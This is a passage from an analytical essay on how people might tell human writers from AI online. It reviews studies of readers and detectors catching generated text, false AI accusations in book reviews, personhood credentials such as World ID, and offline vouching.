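Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, ran a better-balanced test and found a large difference between readers. They took short non-fiction articles from American publications and had a model write another article under each headline. Four people who rarely or never used models for writing correctly identified 57% of the generated articles, but they also labelled about 52% of the human ones as generated. They were close to guessing, though they were confident in their answers.

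Five people who often used models for writing or editing did far better. Across 300 articles, half of them generated, their majority vote was wrong once. They had no training and no feedback on their mistakes. They looked for formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings, a lack of originality, and words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". The inexperienced readers mistook unusual words or a neutral tone for signs of a machine.

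Someone reading a blog has no panel to vote with, however, and the five readers were less reliable individually. Each caught between 59% and 97% of the generated articles and mistook between 1% and 12% of the human ones for generated. The weakest reader relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, much as the Finnish judges did. That reader caught only 5 of the 30 articles written by OpenAI's o1-Pro, and none of another 30 after the researchers had the model disguise its style.

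The experiment shows that people could learn to recognise the models of 2024. One of its five expert readers had stood out in a first trial, and the researchers then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. They paid all five to write a paragraph explaining each decision. Ordinary readers don't take such care, and today's models may have lost some of the traits that made the older ones recognisable.

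In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help. Twelve of them saw a warning that an AI detector would scan the result. Judges then compared a warned writer's piece with an unwarned writer's and chose the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece in 54% of 1,999 comparisons.

This figure is not a detection rate, because both groups had the chatbot and most writers in both pasted in its text almost unchanged. Most pairs therefore contained no human-written piece to find. The effect is also fragile. Tabach treated the judgements as independent, although they all concerned the same 41 pieces. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and without that person's two pieces the figure drops to 52%, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing on the same test.

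That writer's result may be the most interesting in the study. Judges chose the two unaided pieces as human in 133 of 178 comparisons (75%). One writer is limited evidence, but this one passed the reverse Turing test, apparently without any special trick, in prose with plenty of contractions and personal phrasing.

### How often readers accuse authors

None of these experiments shows that people are suspicious in ordinary life, because the researchers told their judges to look for a machine. Book reviews are better evidence, since nobody asks reviewers whether a person or a machine wrote the book.

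Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026 and used a model to identify those that accused the book of being AI-written. The model flagged 38 (4.4%). For books about generative AI the share was 35.1%, though all 13 accusations concerned three titles. In every other category, including gardening and American history, the share was below 6%.

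Three years after ChatGPT, even dissatisfied reviewers seldom raised the possibility that a model had written the book. This is evidence against Appleton's strong claim that readers will assume everyone is a model until proved otherwise. But reviews may miss some suspicion, since people who suspect a book may not buy it, and those who buy it may not mention their doubts. Bestsellers also often have known authors and publishers, unlike the unfamiliar blogs and accounts she had in mind.

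Some accusations had solid evidence, such as an author who seemed not to exist or a colouring book with AI-generated pictures. Others were plainly false, such as those two reviewers made against books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify, 7 gave no evidence. "AI-generated" seems to be becoming a general insult for dull prose, and reviewers use it more readily when the book is about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallowness, 13.0% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for non-technical books.

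The people who wrote those two older books could not have protected themselves by writing differently, because a reader who uses "AI-generated" to mean "bad" isn't weighing evidence about who wrote the text.

### The burden of proof

Nicholas Ferrell, who runs The New Leaf Journal, agrees with Appleton that generated content will flood the web but objects to her reverse Turing test, in which writers must prove that they are human. He acknowledges that she poses it as an interesting question, not a literal duty, but still thinks the framing is wrong. He argues that writers can't control what strangers believe and owe readers only work that is worth their time. He sees no more need to prove that he isn't a model than to prove that he is the site's only administrator.

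Ferrell wants writers to aim for work made "by humans, for humans". This standard also excludes some human writers, such as those who stuff articles with keywords for search engines or write reviews only to sell products through links. He accepts most of Appleton's practical advice, but he is wary of fashionable memes because they soon become unintelligible. He suggests that writers develop their own phrases and vouch for one another by linking to work they admire.

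This is sound advice for someone in Ferrell's position, and it avoids an unwinnable contest over slang. But he can be indifferent because he has little to lose when a reader mistakes him for a machine and closes the page. Appleton wants writing to lead to friendships and work, and a newcomer who hopes for the same loses a chance at them each time a reader leaves, usually without finding out why.

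Students can lose much more, because a teacher or university may act on the doubt. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on the abstracts of published research papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 1%. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's open model made mistakes more often than that on ordinary web pages.

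Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of the researchers may have used a model, so these flags are not confirmed false alarms. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology, and nobody knows how much of that gap comes from AI use and how much from differences in writing style between the fields.

Karr and colleagues then had a model polish the recent abstracts, and Pangram flagged 80% of the results. After they ran generated and polished versions through a program designed to evade detectors, the two detectors flagged 4% or fewer. A student who openly uses a model to polish an essay could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who generates a whole essay and disguises it. The polishing prompt asked for more than corrected grammar, so the 80% figure may not apply to lighter editing.

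Honest writers should not bear the burden of proof, but telling such a student so is little help at a disciplinary hearing. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation of the work. Appleton's list includes nothing similar. It is harder to prompt a model for a record of how somebody wrote a text than for slang, though a determined cheat could invent drafts too.

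### Standards for human writing

Appleton also forecasts that readers will demand more of human writers once competent automated prose is easy to produce. She expects models to raise the minimum quality of writing by helping people who have less schooling or write in a second language. Among other writers, she thinks some will let models do too much of their thinking and become duller, while others will use models as research assistants and debating partners, write the words themselves, and improve.

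In the warned-writers experiment, 35 of the 41 pieces overlapped heavily with the chatbot's own text, which suggests that people were letting it write for them. But the task was unpaid and had no consequences, so this is weak evidence of how people write when they care about the result.

There is little evidence that readers now hold people to a higher standard. The reviewers Dibia studied complained about shallow books, but reviewers have always done that. Bestsellers accused of being written by AI ranked no lower than the others, although Dibia could only look at books that had sold well.

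Other research casts doubt on the assumption that the best writing will remain human. Dibia cites two experiments. In one, readers rated generated poems above human ones for rhythm and beauty. In the second, by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers preferred the output of models trained on copyrighted books to the work of expert writers. Leading detectors caught 97% of the literary prose produced by ordinary prompting, but only 3% of the prose from a model trained further on one author's books. If a model can match an admired style that closely, good prose will be weak evidence that a person wrote it.

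The division among writers is the least tested part of Appleton's forecast. To test it, researchers would need to follow the same writers for several years, record how they used models, and have readers judge their work without knowing how each writer had used them.

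## Human verification and meeting in person

Models can imitate slang and personal style, so neither is good evidence that a writer is human. Appleton also lists two proofs that don't depend on how someone writes. An institution can check a person once and certify them, or the person can meet the reader face to face.

### Certified humans

In her essay, Appleton imagines people registering their accounts or websites in person and receiving a badge that marks them as a "Real Human". Her mock-up of Google's search results shows the badge beside some entries. In the talk, the certifier gives each person a cryptographic key, a secret number for signing whatever they publish. Software can then check that a signature came from the key's holder.

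Appleton finds human verification the least interesting idea on her list and calls it "susceptible to abuse, and ultimately impractical". She also dislikes how it would affect anonymity, because a key that signs all of someone's work ties that work to one identity.

Her example is Worldcoin, now called World, a company Altman helped found. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes its Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises. If the Orb confirms that the person is human and has not enrolled before, they receive a credential called a World ID.

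### Proving personhood without giving a name

Websites have long used cheaper checks to keep bots out, and *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) explains why these are failing. Models can solve many CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites set for visitors, and bot operators can pay people a fraction of a cent per puzzle to solve the rest. Fraudsters can get phone numbers in bulk and fake a selfie with a driving licence. Elon Musk introduced paid subscriptions on Twitter partly to deter bots, but fees are hardest on poorer users and don't stop a scheme that earns more than the fees.

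Adler and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, propose a credential that shows only that its holder is a person. It relies on two assumptions about AI, that it cannot pass for a human offline and cannot break modern cryptography. Suppose Ana wants to join a forum that allows one account per person:

1. Ana enrols with an issuer, such as a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that she is real and that it has not given her a credential before. It can use an identity document, a biometric such as an iris scan, or the word of people it already trusts.
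2. Her phone creates two linked numbers. She keeps the private key secret, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones. Nobody can feasibly work out the first from the second. The issuer can note that it has served the holder of Ana's passport without noting which key is hers.
3. When the forum asks for proof, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is "I hold the private key for one of the public keys on this list." The forum can confirm this but cannot tell which key it is.
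4. The phone also combines her credential with the forum's name to compute a number called a nullifier. It is always the same for Ana on this forum, so the forum can refuse her if she tries to open a second account. The proof has to cover this number too, or she could make up a new one each time.

Ana has a different nullifier on each site, so two sites cannot match their records to find out that they share a user. The issuer doesn't learn where she uses the credential either. This addresses Appleton's complaint about a key that links everything, although sites can still track Ana in other ways, such as through her browser.

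However, this privacy also means that a reader who enjoys Ana's forum posts can't use the credential to confirm that she also writes a certain blog. If she wants readers to follow her from place to place, as Appleton does, she has to connect the accounts herself. Privacy also makes a lost phone harder to deal with, because an issuer that never recorded which key was Ana's can't tell which key to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials could expire quickly, so that a lost or stolen one is soon useless.

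### What a badge cannot show

A credential shows that an account belongs to a real person, but that person may not have written the posts. In Appleton's hypothetical, the author Nigel would pass every check because he is a real and unique person. He could verify each of his accounts and then hand them all to his AI agent.

The Genetic Guardians would have more trouble. If a platform accepts one account per credential, their 1,000 fake influencers would need 1,000 credentials. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single institution controls who can take part. With five issuers, each person could hold five credentials, and the lobby group would need 200 willing people instead of 1,000. Finding them would still be much harder than starting 1,000 agents. But Adler and colleagues warn that people might verify accounts and then hand them over to bots, much as people solve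 CAPTCHAs for bots today.

In March 2026, World introduced AgentKit, which lets agents act on behalf of verified people, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*. This could help a shop decide whether to deal with somebody's software assistant, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a person chose the words.

Dolezal and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proof of human origin may have to replace detectors, and point to standards that attach a signed history to a file. This works better for photographs than for prose, because a camera can sign a picture as it takes it, but a person could still copy out a model's paragraph on a keyboard that signed every keystroke.

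### World ID in use

World has enrolled far more people than "impractical" might suggest, but its headline figures include people who haven't been verified. In April 2025 it claimed 26.1 million World IDs, but Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found that only 12.35 million holders had verified themselves. The proportion was similar in July 2026, when Eightco (2026), a company that invests in World's token, reported 39 million members and just over 18 million people verified by an Orb.

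Growth has also slowed. The number of verified people rose from 10 million in January 2025 to 16.9 million that September, when Eightco (2025) gave a goal of 100 million within a year. Over the next ten months, World added between one and two million more. Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million verified humans amid continued legal blocks* describes how World has paid people in its own token to sign up, so enrolment is a poor measure of how many people want to prove their humanity.

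Regulators have objected to World on privacy grounds. By June 2025 it faced bans in Spain and Hong Kong and investigations in Germany and Argentina, according to Fortune (2025). Its parent company, Tools for Humanity, replied that it stores no personal or biometric data and that verification information stays on the user's phone. The cryptography can protect people from the sites they visit, but they still have to trust the scanner when they enrol. World has published the Orb's designs. Adler and colleagues welcome this but say it doesn't fully settle whether a given device can be trusted.

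Even so, businesses have begun to use the scheme. In April 2026, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) listed tests or planned uses at the electronic signature company Docusign, the dating app Tinder and the login company Okta, as well as a tool for reserving concert tickets for verified humans. On 18 October, Zoom made World ID available to its business customers. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) explains that callers use a phone camera and an app that compares them with the encrypted record from the Orb. A blue badge then marks them as human and as the person they claim to be, which is more than a pure personhood credential would show. The business customer decides which calls require verification.

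The list of early users is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Torpey points out that two of the first firms to sign up for the Zoom check, Pantera Capital and the cryptocurrency arm of Bain Capital, had bought World's token. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reports that buyers in the July 2026 sale, which Pantera led, agreed not to sell for 12 months. Both firms therefore stand to gain if other companies sign up too.

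"Impractical" still describes the use Appleton had in mind, a badge beside writing on the open web, though it is too strong for a bank that wants to check a dozen people before a sensitive call. About one person in 450 worldwide has been to an Orb, so a site that required World ID would exclude nearly everyone. If the badge were optional, readers could infer almost nothing from its absence, because most human writers would not have one.

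### Meeting and vouching

Appleton expects people to fall back on meeting offline, and calls the extra value of such meetings the "meatspace premium". Two people who have had coffee together know that the other is a real person. Each can then vouch for others they have met, so a writer in Leeds might accept that a stranger in Toronto is real because a mutual friend has met them both.

Such a network needs no scanner or central register, but it becomes less reliable as the chain of people vouching gets longer. If each person's word is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, a chain of four is right only about 81% of the time. Adler and colleagues say that vouching is better at showing that someone exists than that they are unique, since a person can join separate social circles under different names. Such duplicate identities would ruin an online vote but matter less to somebody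 looking for a friend.

Appleton takes part of this forecast from Lars Doucet's *AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off*, which borrows an economist's account of the used car market. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so they offer less for every car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the cars left on the market are worse on average. Offers then fall again, and eventually only lemons are for sale.

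Doucet applies this to attention. Someone who answers a call from an unknown number pays with their time, and Doucet thinks people stop paying once too many callers are fake. The same thing could happen with strangers online. Suppose that a real contact is worth 10 to you, a fake one is worth nothing, and approaching somebody costs 4 in time and effort. If p is the share of accounts that are real, the average gain from an approach is:

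gain = 10p − 4

Approaching strangers is worthwhile on average only while p, the share of members who are real, is above 40%. In a forum with 60 real members and 40 fake ones, the average gain is 2. If another 60 fakes join, p falls to 37.5% and the average gain to −0.25, so sensible people stop writing to strangers. If 20 real members then leave because nobody contacts them, p falls to about 29% and the average gain to about −1.1, which gives the others more reason to leave.

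The threshold depends on how much effort the contact takes. If reading a stranger's post takes only 1 unit of effort, it remains worthwhile until fewer than 10% of authors are real. People could therefore go on reading strangers long after they had given up meeting them. The spiral also depends on fakes being worthless. If someone values a chatbot's company at 5, the gain becomes 1 + 5p, which is positive even when every account is fake. Doucet says the forecast could fail if AI perfectly replaces human contact, and expects some people to sink further into the online world.

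Besides meeting offline, people can stop the spiral by getting the information they lack. Doucet mentions vehicle history reports, which inform car buyers, and caller ID, which informs people answering the phone. In the forum, a badge that only real people could hold would provide that information, raising p to 1 among members who had one. Doucet's argument therefore implies demand for verified accounts and invitation-only groups as well as for cafés, and Appleton forecasts all three.

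### Video calls, events and cities

Appleton wrote in January 2023 that people could still confirm over Zoom that someone was human, but that this defence would not last long. By August 2024, Adler and colleagues cited convincing fake video calls that impersonated executives and politicians. As she expected, a live face on a video call is no longer proof by itself. But those cases don't show how common such fakes are, and impersonating an executive can be far more profitable than impersonating an obscure blogger.

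Appleton predicts in her talk that meeting offline will be "the only way to confirm humanity", but Zoom's customers can keep their video calls and add a check that participants are human. World ID requires a physical visit to a machine, but one visit can replace many meetings between people. If such checks become common, they will reduce the extra value of meeting in person.

Her forecasts that people will prefer in-person events and move back to cities are harder to test. She expected both within about five years, by 2028, but gave no figures for either. A rise in attendance since 2023 would be weak evidence, because the pandemic had closed most venues and audiences would have returned anyway. A better test would compare meetings where a fake participant is a real danger, such as job interviews and first dates, with concerts and football matches. In-person attendance should rise in both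 groups as they recover from the pandemic, but it should rise more in the first if people also doubt who is real.

In-person exams would be a misleading example of human verification. A university that brings students back into an exam hall is worried that they will use an AI model. It usually knows that its students are real people, and it would have the same worry even if nobody online were fake.

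House prices can't settle the question about cities either, because Doucet predicts that they will rise for two reasons, and only one involves people seeking company. The other is an old economic argument that landowners capture much of any gain in productivity through higher rents. Prices could therefore rise because AI makes workers more productive, even if nobody spends less time online. Doucet worked for a property valuation company whose lead investor was a fund led by Altman, and disclosed this at the top of the essay.

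Appleton's own trust network gives people less reason to move to a big city. Someone in a small town who attends one conference a year can meet a few dozen people, each of whom can vouch for others. They still need to travel occasionally, but that is much cheaper than living in London.

### People who cannot meet in person

Even occasional travel is too much for some people. Appleton's list includes disabled people, carers and people in remote places, and her talk adds parents of young children and those who can't afford expensive cities. She says relying on offline proof "sadly undoes a lot of the connective, equalising power" of the early web, and admits she has no good remedy. Kissane's criticism of retreat implies that newcomers would struggle too, because they have not yet met anyone who could vouch for them.

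Some of these people might do better with the institutional verification that Appleton dismisses. Adler and colleagues note that an issuer need not see applicants in person if it can check a document they already had to appear in person to get, such as a passport. A carer with a passport could then enrol from home and would not have to keep attending events to stay trusted.

The credential would exclude some people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may find one especially hard to get. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics, and readers might then dismiss the critics' posts as the work of bots. Adler and colleagues therefore want sites to keep basic services open to people without a credential.

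Ferrell agrees that institutional verification is unwieldy, and proposes in The New Leaf Journal that writers vouch for one another through links instead. This would take much less effort, since nobody would have to scan an eye, show a passport or leave the house. Besides ordinary links, he suggests blogrolls, which are lists of sites that a blogger recommends, and webrings, which are groups of sites that link to one another in a circle. Readers who trust Ferrell can assume that he won't send them to spam.

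Links give some evidence of who wrote a page, since generated text is less common on well-linked sites. But the number of links is easy to fake, because the Genetic Guardians could recommend one another. The reader therefore needs a chain of links that begins with somebody they already trust. A link is also weaker evidence than a personal introduction, because Ferrell can admire an article without having met its author, and could recommend a generated one by mistake. A new writer whom nobody links to yet still has to persuade one reader to try a stranger's work.
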